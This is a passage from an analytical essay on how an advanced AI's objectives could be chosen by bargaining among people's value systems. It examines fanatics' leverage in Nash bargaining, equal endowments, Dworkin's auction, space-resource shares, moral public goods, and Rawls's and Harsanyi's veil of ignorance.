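### When the compromise is also harmful

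A party that accepts harmless resources is relatively easy to deal with, but Cederborg's fanatics want others punished. Suppose they make up 1% of the population, value the maximum punishment at 1 and a lesser punishment at 0.5, and get nothing from harmless resources. The others value the lesser punishment at −100. By the same algebra, the Nash solution with population weights imposes the lesser punishment for certain once the others value the maximum punishment at about −990,000. At that point, their drop in utility from heaven to the maximum punishment is about 9,800 times their drop from heaven to the lesser one.

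The objection depends heavily on how much worse the maximum punishment could be. A critic in the comments argued that utilities with a lower limit describe human preferences better. If the lesser punishment is already close to that limit, the maximum one is hardly worse, and the fanatics gain little leverage. The critic compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which a minuscule chance of an enormous payoff dominates a decision.

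Cederborg replied that one fanatic in 100, or even in 1,000, is not a minuscule chance, which seems right. Cederborg also argued that a powerful AI could devise horrors beyond human comprehension, while the lesser punishment is limited to what its victims can understand. This is harder to assess. The AI's ingenuity matters only if people's aversion grows enough with it that they would accept the lesser punishment for certain to avoid a 1 in 9,800 chance of the greater one.

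The fanatics might also divide their opponents. In another version from the comments, half the heretics are willing to convert, and the fanatics agree to spare them if they vote to punish the other half. The Nash formula leaves out such partial deals, but delegates in a parliament could make them.

### Sincere hatred and pretended hatred

Cederborg and Yudkowsky both stipulate that the harmful party really wants others to suffer. Someone who threatens harm only to get concessions would not choose hell after winning the lottery. If the AI calculates the random-dictator point from people's true preferences, it therefore gives such a person no extra leverage. (Whether powerful people would carry out threats against the whole arrangement is a separate problem.)

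The AI has to distinguish a harmful party from a selfish person pretending to be one. Suppose a selfish person values all the resources at 1 and has no interest in hell. In the 100-person example, this person gets 1% of the resources by being honest, but could get 3% by pretending to be the harmful party. The lie would backfire only if the talks failed and this person then won the draw, because the AI would create a hell that nobody wanted. Since the parties expect to reach a deal, that risk may not be much of a deterrent.

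Sincere hatred on this scale has real precedents. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800 partly to fanatical ideologies, whose followers typically believe that their enemies deserve extreme punishment. A reply in the discussion below the text distinguishes fanatics from conquerors, who have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and would be more open to trade. Fanatics may also treat any compromise as a betrayal of sacred values, in which case they would turn down the harmless 3%.

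Coherent extrapolated volition might solve the problem at an earlier stage, because better information could change what the fanatics want. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival family but could be talked out of it by a long conversation about what revenge does to societies. Perhaps everyone who wants hell for others would change their mind in a similar way. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* offers some support for this, describing many followers of fanatical movements as ordinary people capable of reform. But it also describes the most committed as closed to any evidence, so some of them might still want to punish others. A designer could guarantee that nobody does by building an extrapolation procedure that always removes vindictiveness, but that procedure would itself be a moral filter.

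### Repairing the bargain

The simplest filter ignores every preference about other people's lives. The harmful party would then count only as someone who wants resources. The filter also protects minorities from majorities. For example, if most people found gay sex disgusting and wanted nobody to have it, the AI would give that wish no weight.

The filter rests on the moral judgement that people should have a say only over their own lives. Many people would reject this, including parents who care more about their children's future than their own. The filter would also exclude preferences held on behalf of those who aren't represented in the bargain. The animal-rights supporters in Arbital's example would lose their influence over how others treat animals, and the animals have no delegates.

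#### Forbidding harm in the fallback

A narrower repair leaves everyone's preferences alone but bars the winner of the lottery from hurting anyone. The winner could still take all the resources. The harmful party's fallback would drop to 0.005 and the others' would rise to 0.99. No deal would make both sides better off than this, so the harmful party would get exactly 1% of the resources however bad hell was.

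It is hard to decide what counts as harm. In this example, taking all the resources from 99 people counts as harmless, which most of them would dispute. A religious traditionalist may think that letting neighbours sin harms them, and a vegetarian may think it harmful to let them farm animals. A ban on everything that any party considers harmful would leave the winner with almost nothing to choose. A ban on torture alone would be much easier to agree on, but it would still require the designer to overrule the fanatics before the bargain begins.

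Giving everyone a veto to avoid that judgement would mean that the AI could act only in ways that each person preferred to a world without it. Two people would be enough to block everything if one believed that an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse than no AI, and the other refused to be punished as a heretic.

#### Influence over preferences about oneself

Under Cederborg's own proposal, the AI counts a preference about a particular person, whom he calls Steve, only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of its being counted. Everyone gets the same protection. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve fails both tests, so the threat of maximum punishment disappears and his delegate has no reason to accept the lesser punishment. A parent's love for a child still counts, so this rule discards less than the filter that ignores every preference about others.

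The rule treats goodwill and hostility differently, and it relies on some account of well-being. An inquisitor, for example, may sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul. Cederborg thinks that essentially any common-sense reading of the rule would remove the threat. That is plausible when the fanatics want Steve to suffer for its own sake, but less so when they think suffering is good for him. The rule would also give no weight to a crime victim's wish to see the attacker punished, unless the attacker approved, even though many people regard that wish as a legitimate demand for justice.

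Some hostile preferences may also not mention their victims. In the comments, Cederborg explains that the fanatics consider any AI that leaves heretics unpunished to be unethical, and they do not want an unethical AI to decide the world's fate. That appears to be a preference about the AI, so the rule works only if it accounts for the fact that satisfying the preference would require hurting Steve.

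Cederborg gave this explanation in reply to a suggestion that people could have all knowledge of their existence erased from others' minds. Cederborg objected that this would not satisfy the fanatics, who want heretics punished whether or not they know who the heretics are.

Cederborg does not think the rule is enough to make an AI safe, and he does not expect it to persuade people who hate all humans or people who don't care what kind of AI gets built. He argues that everyone else has a strong interest in this protection. He goes further and rejects any AI that does what a group wants, because billions of other people would decide which preferences about Steve the AI adopts. This objection seems too sweeping when applied to bargaining. A deal cannot leave Steve below his fallback, so a baseline with a decent fallback also limits what others can do to him.

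#### Bargaining twice

Another repair is to bargain twice, counting preferences about other people's experiences only the second time. For the first bargain, the AI replaces each person's utility with a version that imagines everyone else's experiences are already exactly as that person would like. A fanatic then has nothing to gain from actually punishing anyone. The disagreement point is that everybody dies, which is the assumed outcome without a well-designed AI. The AI then calculates each person's utility from the resulting deal using their real preferences. These utilities become the disagreement point for the second bargain, in which all real preferences count.

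If the harmful party's harmless use of resources affects only its own life, and everyone values death at 0, the first bargain gives it 1% of the resources. The second bargain cannot introduce hell, because the other 99 would refuse, but it allows trades that a permanent filter would prevent. For example, if two neighbours each do something that matters little to themselves but disgusts the other, they can both agree to stop.

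The procedure lets people arrange their own experiences, which can go wrong if those experiences contain another person. A fanatic might want to experience a perfect simulation of Steve suffering. The fanatic could get this in the first bargain, and Steve would then have to bargain from a fallback that included it. A ban on copying existing people without their consent would help, but the designer would have to supply it as another moral rule.

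The procedure also includes only people who are alive when the AI starts. A fanatic could use a private share of the future to create new people and torment them, and nobody would bargain on their behalf unless an existing person cared about them. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that suffering could reach an astronomical scale even if fanatics controlled only 1% of the accessible universe.

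### Whether equal shares or a veil would help

Equal shares do not solve the problem by themselves. Suppose the harmful party can spend its 1% of the resources on hurting the others, and that doing so causes 1% of the damage of hell. Its fallback is 0.01. The others get 0.99 from their own resources and lose 1 from the damage, which leaves them at −0.01. These are the same numbers as in the lottery, so the Nash solution again gives the harmful party about 3%.

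An equal endowment therefore needs a rule against using one's share to hurt other people. This rule may be easier to justify here than in the lottery, because ordinary property rights already have such limits, while a dictator's power by definition has none. The rule must still define harm and specify whether newly created people have the same protection.

A veil of ignorance deals with the harmful party more directly. Suppose someone has an equal chance of being any of the 100 people and wants the highest expected utility. Heaven for the 99 is worth 0.99, and hell is worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98.99, so this person chooses heaven and gives the harmful party nothing. They would choose hell only if the harmful party valued it at more than 9,999, on a scale where everyone else values heaven at 1. But the calculation requires a common scale for different people's utilities, which the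 Nash solution does not need.

If the person behind the veil followed maximin instead, the same common scale would give the harmful party two thirds of the resources. The harmful party gets half as much utility as the others from the same share, so the worst-off person does best when the harmful party's share is twice the others'. It would receive the same share if it had expensive tastes instead of a desire to hurt people.

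## Equal endowments: starting everyone with the same share of resources

An equal endowment makes people's resources equal, not their satisfaction, so it needs no common scale for their utilities. Each person starts with the same share of the resources and uses it according to their own values. Two people can trade if both would gain, and either can refuse and keep what they have.

The best argument for this baseline is that nobody has to accept anyone else's view of what the future should contain. Nobody can complain of having started with less, and the people trading agreed to every later departure from equality. The baseline also ignores present wealth, so it passes the test for power bias. It leaves nobody at risk of getting nothing, unlike a lottery over who decides.

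### Dworkin's auction

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described the best-known version in 1981. Shipwreck survivors reach an uninhabited island rich in resources. They give everyone the same number of clamshells, which are useful only as money, and auction off the whole island. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until each lot has exactly one buyer. Anyone can ask for the lots to be divided differently, and the survivors can repeat the auction until everybody is content.

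The result passes what Dworkin called the *envy test*, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's bundle of resources to their own. Anyone who did could have bought that bundle instead, since everyone had the same number of clamshells. The test applies to resources, not happiness, so the division still passes if a gloomy survivor envies a cheerful one's temperament.

Economists call a division *envy-free* if no one prefers someone else's share to their own. Identical bundles are envy-free, but they are wasteful when people have different tastes. In a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*, everyone has the same budget, and prices settle where people's purchases exactly use up what is available. Under standard assumptions, the result is envy-free and on the Pareto frontier.

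Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100 units of land and 100 units of computing time. Ana gets a utility of 3 from each unit of land and 1 from each unit of computing time, while Ben gets 1 from each unit of either. Each starts with 50 units of land and 50 of computing time. The market clears only if land and computing time have the same price per unit, and Ana then trades all her computing time for all of Ben's land.

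| Division | Ana's land and computing time | Ben's land and computing time | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bundles | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 200 and 100 |
| Market from equal incomes | 100 and 0 | 0 and 100 | 300 and 100 |
| Nash solution from equal bundles | 83 and 0 | 17 and 100 | 250 and 117 |

Neither envies the other after trading in the market, but Ana gets the entire gain. If they bargain instead, Ben can hold out for better terms, and under the Nash solution he keeps about 17 units of land. An equal start therefore does not determine how people divide the gains from trade. The market result here matches the Nash solution with both disagreement utilities set to zero, as though neither had owned anything.

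Bargaining can also bring envy back. If two people in a larger group have identical tastes but one is more cautious about risk, the Nash formula gives the more cautious person a smaller gain, and they would rather have the other's bundle.

### What an equal share is worth

With equal endowments, the disagreement point is the utility each party would get if every party spent its own share and nobody traded. A value system's share is the sum of its adherents' shares.

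When utility is proportional to resources, this gives the same numbers as the random-dictator point. One person in 100 gets 1% of the resources for certain instead of a 1% chance of all of them, and both are worth 0.01 if having everything is worth 1. When returns diminish, the certain share is worth more. If utility is the square root of the fraction of resources a person has, 1% is worth 0.1, ten times as much as the lottery ticket. (Both comparisons assume that people care only about their own resources.)

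Giving each party a share outright, instead of a chance of controlling everything, can change the final deal, as Lloyd shows in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. A donor has 60% credence in a moral theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. The health theory's utility is the square root of its fraction of the budget, and the other theory's utility is simply its fraction. At the random-dictator point, the health theory has a 60% chance of getting the whole budget. Under its utility function, that is only as good as getting 36% for certain, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. This weakens its bargaining position, and the Nash solution gives it only about half the budget. If it instead owns 60% outright, it keeps 60%, because no deal can make both theories better off. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money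 for being risk-averse.

For projects that need a minimum scale, a guaranteed share of the resources can be worth less than a chance at all of them. If two parties each need 60 of 100 units to achieve anything, 50 units are useless to both, while a coin toss for all 100 gives each a 50% chance of success. They would agree to pool their shares and toss the coin. But if only one of them has such a project, the other may have no reason to gamble.

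### Moral theories as property owners

Lloyd's proposal is for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets a share of that person's money and working time equal to the person's credence in it, and the theories can trade.

In one of Lloyd's examples, Kathleen is choosing a career and deciding where to donate. According to one theory, the world most needs her to do climate research, and according to the other, her donations to global health. The climate theory can trade its share of her donations for some of the health theory's share of her working hours. Kathleen then spends more time on research than her credence alone would suggest, and all her donations go to global health. This works less well if she cannot do research part-time. If the climate theory's share is too small to trade for all her hours, it might be better according to both theories for her to work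 as a software developer and divide her earnings between the two causes.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use the same starting shares and choose among possible trades with the Nash formula. Lloyd's earlier version uses a different rule, which also works for theories that do not rank gambles in the standard way. In one of their cases, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. If each theory's half of her money is spent on what that theory favours, one half funds fertility treatment and the other funds contraception. The effects cancel out, so both theories get a utility of 0.

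Spending everything on malaria nets would be worth 3 to each theory, and spending everything on its own favourite project would be worth 10. Neither theory would switch to nets on its own, since it would lose 5 from its own project and gain only 1.5 from the nets. The Nash solution is for both to switch.

Shares are harder to apply when a decision is all-or-nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that each theory could instead get a ticket in a random-dictator lottery, where the theory drawn makes the decision. In their example, a rescuer can save either ten giraffes or twenty canaries from a flooding mine, or leave both shafts open and save some of each. For two theories with equal credence, the lottery has expected values of 15 and 7.5. The compromise is worth more to both, at 16 and 8, so they agree on it.

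Some choices about an advanced AI may also be all-or-nothing, such as whether humanity should settle other star systems. If there is no acceptable compromise, somebody has to hold the lottery or replace it with another rule. Kaczmarek and colleagues also consider picking the option most likely to win the lottery, but that leaves the minority with no chance of winning, as counting votes did in the moral parliament. They disagree about the lottery itself. One of them finds it plausible to decide at random whether to push a man in front of a trolley, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

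### Shares of the Sun and the galaxies

The closest existing proposals for giving equal shares to people, rather than to theories, concern resources in space, most of which nobody owns yet. *Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026) sketches a legal claim for each person to one nine-billionth of the Sun's energy output. Each share is roughly 2,000 times the power all of humanity uses today. Anyone who collects more than their share would have to rent the excess from other people, who each set their own price. A central system would match the collector with the cheapest share available.

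Power could still affect the result if owners can also lease their shares privately. A solar company might, for example, hire only people who lease it their sunlight at a discount. Somebody would also have to decide when to start the scheme, since charging rent while most sunlight goes unused would discourage people from collecting it. But waiting is also risky, and *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that one country or company could use a temporary technological lead to seize unowned resources in the solar system.

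The most detailed plan accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan covers how to allocate distant galaxies. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team left the galaxy allocation out of the main text because auctioning galaxies might put policymakers off.

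The main scenario instead gives each person a citizen's dividend, linked to computing power, that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Proposals for universal capital would give people an ownership stake rather than an income. The difference matters in a bargain because a dividend counts toward a person's fallback only if the government would keep paying it after the talks failed. Ownership also depends on others, since somebody has to enforce it, and participants in *On Owning Galaxies* dispute whether property rights would survive superintelligence.

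In the scenario's epilogue, people can sell their claims on space for assets on Earth, so the rich could buy up much of the universe. Critics objected in 2026 that this would create a permanent underclass, even if its members were wealthy by present standards. Resources on this scale could extend people's lives as well as provide luxuries. If lifespan rose in proportion to resources, a person with one galaxy would live a thousandth as long as a person with a thousand.

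In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter doubted that many people would sell their claims, since each would cover about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe and there might not be enough money on Earth to tempt more than a small minority. But when Russia's government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many people sold them cheaply, and a small group ended up in control of much of the economy.

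A ban on sales would keep the shares equal, but it would also prevent some of the trades that make an equal endowment attractive. Much of the difficulty arises because the plan equalises only claims on space, so a rich buyer can offer a poor seller things the seller needs now. If the endowment covered everything, nobody would start out richer, although some people might still trade badly. An AI that calculated the bargain from people's informed values could avoid those bad trades too.

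### Goods that everyone values a little

People with equal shares may spend them in ways that everyone would like to change. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can use their galaxy to run simulations of themselves or to create something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of the shared good at 0.001, and does not care about other people's simulations.

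Acting alone, each owner chooses simulations and gets a utility of 1. If they all contributed their galaxies to the shared good, each would get a million times 0.001, which is 1,000. But an owner who kept their galaxy for simulations while everyone else contributed would get about 1,001, so everyone has a reason not to contribute.

Forethought calls the shared good a *moral public good*, because people value its existence for moral reasons and benefit whether or not they contributed to it. Cooperation is more valuable when resources are widely distributed. A single owner of all one million galaxies would use every one for simulations, and fewer than 1,000 equal owners would be worse off if they switched to the shared good.

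A second model divides $100 trillion. People get diminishing returns from basic goods, and they value a dollar spent on their own simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Own simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
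| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Whether the equal endowment is the actual arrangement or only a fallback makes a large difference here. If people really own the galaxies, they need a way to stop each other from free-riding. Forethought considers contracts under which people pay only if enough others sign. A single refusal ruins the deal if everyone has to sign, but if 90% is enough, each person can hope that the others will reach the threshold without them. Forethought therefore favours a government that taxes everyone and lets them vote on what to fund, although a minority may have to pay for things it does not value.

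If equal ownership is only the disagreement point in a bargain that an AI calculates, the Nash solution devotes every galaxy to the shared good and raises each person's utility from 1 to 1,000. Nobody can free-ride, because the deal covers everyone. A random-dictator disagreement point leads to the same result, since a one-in-a-million chance of controlling a million galaxies also gives each person an expected utility of 1.

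People could still gain by lying about their values. Suppose one person falsely claims to care only about their own simulations. The formula has to offer them some gain by that measure, so it gives them almost two galaxies for simulations and spends the rest on the shared good. Their true utility is then about 1,002. If everyone told the same lie, everyone's utility would fall back to 1. Forethought also raises the possibility that people could alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that they no longer have to contribute resources to it.

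The argument depends on people's preferences. Some people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on moral causes however much good the money does, so cooperation would not change how much they give. Equal shares can also reduce spending on the shared good. If each person wants one unit of resources for themselves before anything else, a million owners use a million units on themselves first, while a single owner uses only one.

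The shared good may also be worthless or harmful, for example if people jointly fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Or people might cooperate only within smaller groups. Forethought points out that someone who values benefits to their nation 100 times as much as the universal good would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people.

### What counts as an equal share

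Dworkin saw that equal bidding power is not enough to make an auction fair. Suppose the auctioneer first trades everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret, and then auctions those. The result passes the envy test, but a survivor who hates both is badly off. Dworkin's remedy is to keep resources in a flexible form and divide them finely, so that people can bid for what their plans require.

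With AI, the choice of lots could affect the outcome just as much. A community that cares most about its ancestral valley has little use for a galaxy. Auctioning the valley lets the community bid for it, but also lets outsiders outbid them. Leaving it out would keep it with its current owner, which brings back the status quo baseline for that resource.

Resources in space are easier to include because fewer people already have claims on them. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids nations to appropriate celestial bodies, though the Canadian Bar Association's *Equity in the Space Frontier* describes a dispute over whether the treaty allows mining. The size of each share depends on who counts as a person, and a digital person might try to claim extra shares by running copies of themselves.

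Even a fair auction leaves people with expensive tastes less satisfied than others. Dworkin thought this was right, because the price of a resource reflects how much other people want it, and someone who uses more of what others want should give up something in return. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that people should not be worse off because of tastes they could not help having.

Cohen's objection has some force for value systems, since few people choose their deepest convictions. But compensating people for their convictions would require measuring everyone's satisfaction on a common scale, and it would reward anyone who could pretend convincingly to be hard to satisfy. Many believers would also dislike having their faith treated as a misfortune to be compensated.

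Unequal needs are harder to dismiss, because a person with a severe disability may have to spend most of an equal share on things that others get for free. Dworkin proposed asking how much insurance people would buy if they all faced the same risk of disability and had equal money to spend, then using taxes to fund payments at that level. This adds a limited veil of ignorance to the equal endowment, because people choose the insurance without knowing whether they will need it. The problem may also shrink as total resources grow. If everyone had a nine-billionth of the Sun's output, medical care would probably use up only a tiny part of anyone's share. But people with disabilities that no amount of money could relieve would still be worse off.

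### Effects beyond one's own share

A rule against using one's share to hurt others would be especially hard to enforce in space. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a future in which independent societies settle different galaxies. One of them might create astronomical amounts of suffering, or even find a way to destroy the universe if physics allows it, and its neighbours could take millions of years to find out.

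The AI Futures Project's space plan mentions one remedy, which Forethought develops. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI that nobody in the new colony could overpower. The AI would enforce a short list of rules and otherwise let people govern themselves. Forethought would probably oppose this without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only those rules. Someone would also have to write the rules, which raises the earlier problem of defining harm.

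Commenters on *AI 2040* disagree about how much such rules would achieve. One objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious and secular fanatics. Another replied that the scenario bans slavery and torture, that it could add a right to leave, and that living with religious differences has worked better than fighting over them. A third worried that people would instruct their AIs to keep them faithful to a doctrine forever. A right to leave would not help much if such instructions kept everyone in a community from ever wanting to leave.

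The equal endowment also puts people whose values concern the whole world at a disadvantage. Suppose that Carla and Dev each own half of an area of land. Carla wants to use the land, and her utility is the square root of the fraction she has. Dev's utility is 1 if the whole area stays wild and 0 otherwise. If they do not trade, Carla gets about 0.71 and Dev gets 0. The Nash solution is a lottery with about an 85% chance that Carla uses all the land and a 15% chance that it all stays wild. If bargaining started from the random-dictator point instead, Dev would have a 50% chance of getting what he wants.

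Dev does badly because half the land is useful to him only as something to offer Carla. If he valued each wild unit equally, his own half would already be worth 0.5 to him. Many moral views are closer to Dev's actual view. An opponent of factory farming who can abolish it only on their own land has achieved very little of what they want. People who think everyone should run their own life may find this outcome acceptable. Dev can reply that dividing the land into private shares has already settled the argument against him.

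## The original position: choosing objectives without knowing who one is

To bargain, people need to know what they want and what they would have without a deal. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined a choice in which they know neither. In the original position, the parties choose the basic rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their wealth, class, race, sex, talents, religion and values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, these parties cannot bargain, because they all have the same information and interests. Some philosophers object that this is not a real contract, since one person reasoning alone would reach the same result. That is convenient for an AI designer, because the system could work out what one person behind the veil would choose, without simulating a negotiation among billions.

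Unlike the lottery and equal shares, the original position has no disagreement point, and Rawls left it out deliberately. Earlier theories of the social contract, such as John Locke's, begin in a state of nature where people know their own circumstances, so the rich and powerful can exploit what Rawls called their "threat advantage". Rawls thought Locke's parties could agree to a state in which only men with property vote. He also denied that anyone could say what a person would have had outside society, because people develop their abilities, including language and reason, within society.

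The original position passes the test for power bias because swapping a billionaire's holdings with a farmer's makes no difference to a chooser who could turn out to be either of them. The chooser's decision depends on how they handle not knowing who they are, and the two classic accounts differ on this.

### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi developed one account in the 1950s. His chooser knows everybody's circumstances and values but not which of n people they will turn out to be. They have no reason to think one person likelier than another, so they give each a probability of 1/n. Whoever they become, they will have that person's values, so an outcome is worth to them whatever it is worth to that person. The expected utility of an option is then

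(1/n) × u₁ + (1/n) × u₂ + … + (1/n) × uₙ

which is the population's average utility. If the number of people is fixed, the option with the highest average also has the highest total. A self-interested chooser who maximises expected utility therefore ends up a utilitarian. As Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out, ignorance of who one is does not by itself give priority to the worst-off.

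Harsanyi also had an argument that does not use the veil of ignorance. He proved in 1955 that, under three assumptions, society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The assumptions are that each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the standard conditions for having a utility function, that society's ranking does too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is.

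For example, with two people, a fair coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives each an expected utility of 1, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain (1, 1). Society must therefore be indifferent too. If society also doesn't mind which person gets the 2, the toss is as good as (2, 0). So (2, 0) is as good as (1, 1), and society has no reason to prefer the equal outcome.

### Maximin and the priority of liberty

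Rawls thought the parties should use maximin, the rule that picks the option under which the worst-off party does best. They should choose as though an enemy would assign their places in society.

Suppose 90 people share one value system and 10 share another. An AI could promote the majority's values everywhere, or it could let each group live by its own.

| Option | Utility of each of the 90 | Utility of each of the 10 | Average | Lowest |
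|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity (majority's values everywhere) | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 1 |
| Coexistence (each group lives by its own values) | 8 | 6 | 7.8 | 6 |

Harsanyi's chooser picks uniformity, while a maximin chooser picks coexistence. With these utilities, uniformity has the higher average whenever the minority is smaller than two sevenths of the population, or about 29%. A maximin chooser would pick coexistence even if the minority were one person among eight billion. Averaging does protect small groups from very large losses, though. If uniformity were worth −20 to the minority, its average would fall to 7.0 and Harsanyi's chooser would switch to coexistence.

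Rawls agreed that maximin is a bad rule for most decisions. He gave the example of a choice between a gamble that pays either 0 or n and one that pays either 1/n or 1. Someone following maximin always takes the second gamble, which is foolish when n is large. But he thought the rule made sense under three conditions. First, the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities. Second, the maximin option guarantees something they can live with, so they care relatively little about getting more. Third, every other option could leave them in a position they could not accept.

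Rawls later decided that the condition about probabilities matters least. So even parties who knew their chances should refuse to gamble if losing would be intolerable, especially because they can never renegotiate their agreement. The objectives of an AI powerful enough to determine the long-term future might be just as permanent.

Rawls used this reasoning mainly to defend basic liberties. The parties know that people usually have deep religious or moral convictions, but they don't know their own. Rawls thought that anyone who would risk the freedom to live by their convictions for a chance of more wealth does not take convictions seriously. He concluded that society may restrict a basic liberty only to strengthen the liberties that everyone shares, a rule he called the *priority of liberty*. Fair equality of opportunity comes next, followed by the *difference principle*, which allows economic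 inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

The priority of liberty is probably the most valuable part of Rawls's theory for a value system with few adherents, because it means no gain to the majority can justify suppressing them. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* applies the idea to AI, and its guidelines begin by forbidding systems that threaten anyone's basic liberties. But Rawls gave no formula for resolving conflicts between liberties, such as between one person's free speech and another's security. He expected reasonable people to disagree about these conflicts and to settle them through democratic or judicial procedures, so an AI would need a procedure of this kind too.

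The maximin argument is weaker as a defence of the difference principle. Suppose a compromise gives each member of the majority 9.5 and each member of the minority 5, for an average of 9.05, almost as high as under uniformity. If 5 is enough for a decent life with full liberty, the compromise has no intolerable outcome, and Rawls's conditions give no reason to insist on coexistence, where the minority gets 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that maximin is not rational when the alternative also guarantees liberties, opportunities and a social minimum.

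Another of Rawls's arguments for helping the worst-off concerns the *strains of commitment*. The parties must choose terms they could willingly keep even if they end up at the bottom, and few people could willingly accept less so that richer people can have more. An AI able to enforce any terms would not need willing compliance, but that wouldn't satisfy Rawls, who required principles that people can endorse.

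### Equality as a benchmark

In the general form of Rawls's theory, society should distribute all social goods equally unless an unequal distribution benefits the least favoured. Equality is therefore the benchmark from which the parties depart, but this is different from using equal shares as a disagreement point.

Suppose two people start with 50 units each and could move to (90, 60), (70, 62) or (90, 45). The Nash bargaining solution and Rawls's difference principle both rule out (90, 45), which leaves one person below 50. With equal weights, the Nash solution maximizes the product of the two people's gains over (50, 50). That product is 40 × 10 = 400 for (90, 60) and 20 × 12 = 240 for (70, 62), so it selects (90, 60). The difference principle selects (70, 62) because the worse-off person gets 62 rather than 60. In the bargain, the person who could reach 90 can refuse to cooperate and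 keep their 50, which gives them a claim to much of the gain. People behind the veil can't press this claim for themselves because they don't know whether they will be that person.

### Bargaining behind the veil

The game theorist Ken Binmore combined the veil with a fallback, most accessibly in *Natural Justice* (2005). His parties bargain without knowing which role each will have, but if they fail to agree, things stay as they are now. He kept this fallback because he assumed no outside authority enforces the agreement. After the veil lifts, people keep to the deal only if it serves their interests, and anyone unhappy with their role can demand a new negotiation behind the veil.

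Take the earlier example of 100 units, where one role has 70 without a deal and the other has 10. Each party has an even chance of either role, so each expects 40 if there is no deal. If something could enforce their agreement, they could settle on (50, 50). (The veil alone would not require this. If utility equals units, each party expects 50 from every division, including (100, 0), so they need some other reason to prefer an even split, such as diminishing returns.)

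Without enforcement, an even split would collapse, because whoever turned out to have the stronger role would lose 20 units by keeping the promise. Binmore argued that the parties would instead choose equal gains relative to the fallback, measured on whatever scale their society uses to compare people. If a unit counts the same in both roles, the result is (80, 20), the same as in a bargain with no veil, so Binmore's version fails the test for power bias.

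Power can also affect the choice behind the veil through the scale used to compare people's gains. Binmore thought that culture shapes how people weigh a gain in one role against a gain in another, and that these comparisons gradually adjust to the balance of power. On his account, the fair outcome eventually coincides with the Nash bargain that people would have struck from the status quo without a veil.

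An AI that could enforce any agreement would remove Binmore's reason for keeping the fallback. But the people who control its development would have to accept the agreement before such an AI existed.

### How much the veil hides

A veil that hid only wealth and social position would remove most power bias, but the animal-rights utilitarian and the religious traditionalist would still want different objectives for an AI. They would have to bargain, so they would need a disagreement point. In a dispute about values, the veil can replace the disagreement point only if it also hides each party's values.

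Harsanyi and Rawls both keep choosers from knowing who they are, but Rawls also hides more about their society. Behind Harsanyi's *thin* veil, the chooser knows which values people hold and how many people hold each. Rawls's *thick* veil hides even the society's history, wealth and population, and leaves the parties only general knowledge, such as economics and psychology.

Rawls had good reason to make the veil thick, because unjust institutions shape what people want. In a segregated society, many people may have learned racist preferences, and a chooser behind a thin veil would give those preferences full weight. The same would happen if a company had spent years persuading people to want an AI that served its interests. The test for power bias would miss this, because it holds everyone's values fixed. Rawls's parties know nothing about existing desires, and his principles also limit which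 desires deserve satisfaction, so a fanatic's wish to punish heretics would count for nothing. This deals with harmful value systems, but it relies on a moral judgement that the fanatics reject.

If the parties do not know their values, it is unclear what they are trying to achieve. Philosophers such as Michael Sandel and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that people cannot choose ethical principles without knowing their deepest commitments. Rawls proposed that the parties seek *primary goods*, which are useful for almost any plan of life: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect.

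Like equal shares, primary goods are less useful to people whose values concern the whole world. A religious believer may also object that the veil treats their faith as a personal characteristic, like height, when they think it is true. Rawls would reply that people accept no common religious authority, so a party who doesn't know which faith they will hold has reason to protect every faith. That should persuade believers who want fair terms with people of other faiths, but not those who think truth matters more than fairness.

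#### How many people share each value system

In the example of 100 people, Harsanyi's chooser has a 90% chance of belonging to the majority. A chooser who knew that there were two value systems, but not how many people held each, might give each a 50% chance. Uniformity would then be worth 5.5 and coexistence 7, so the chooser would switch to coexistence. But the result then depends on how the designer counts value systems. If the majority consisted of three denominations and each of the four groups had an equal chance, uniformity would be worth 7.75 and coexistence 7.5.

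Equal chances for individuals avoid this problem but favour large groups. Maximin avoids it too, because it ignores numbers altogether.

#### Whether the chooser is human

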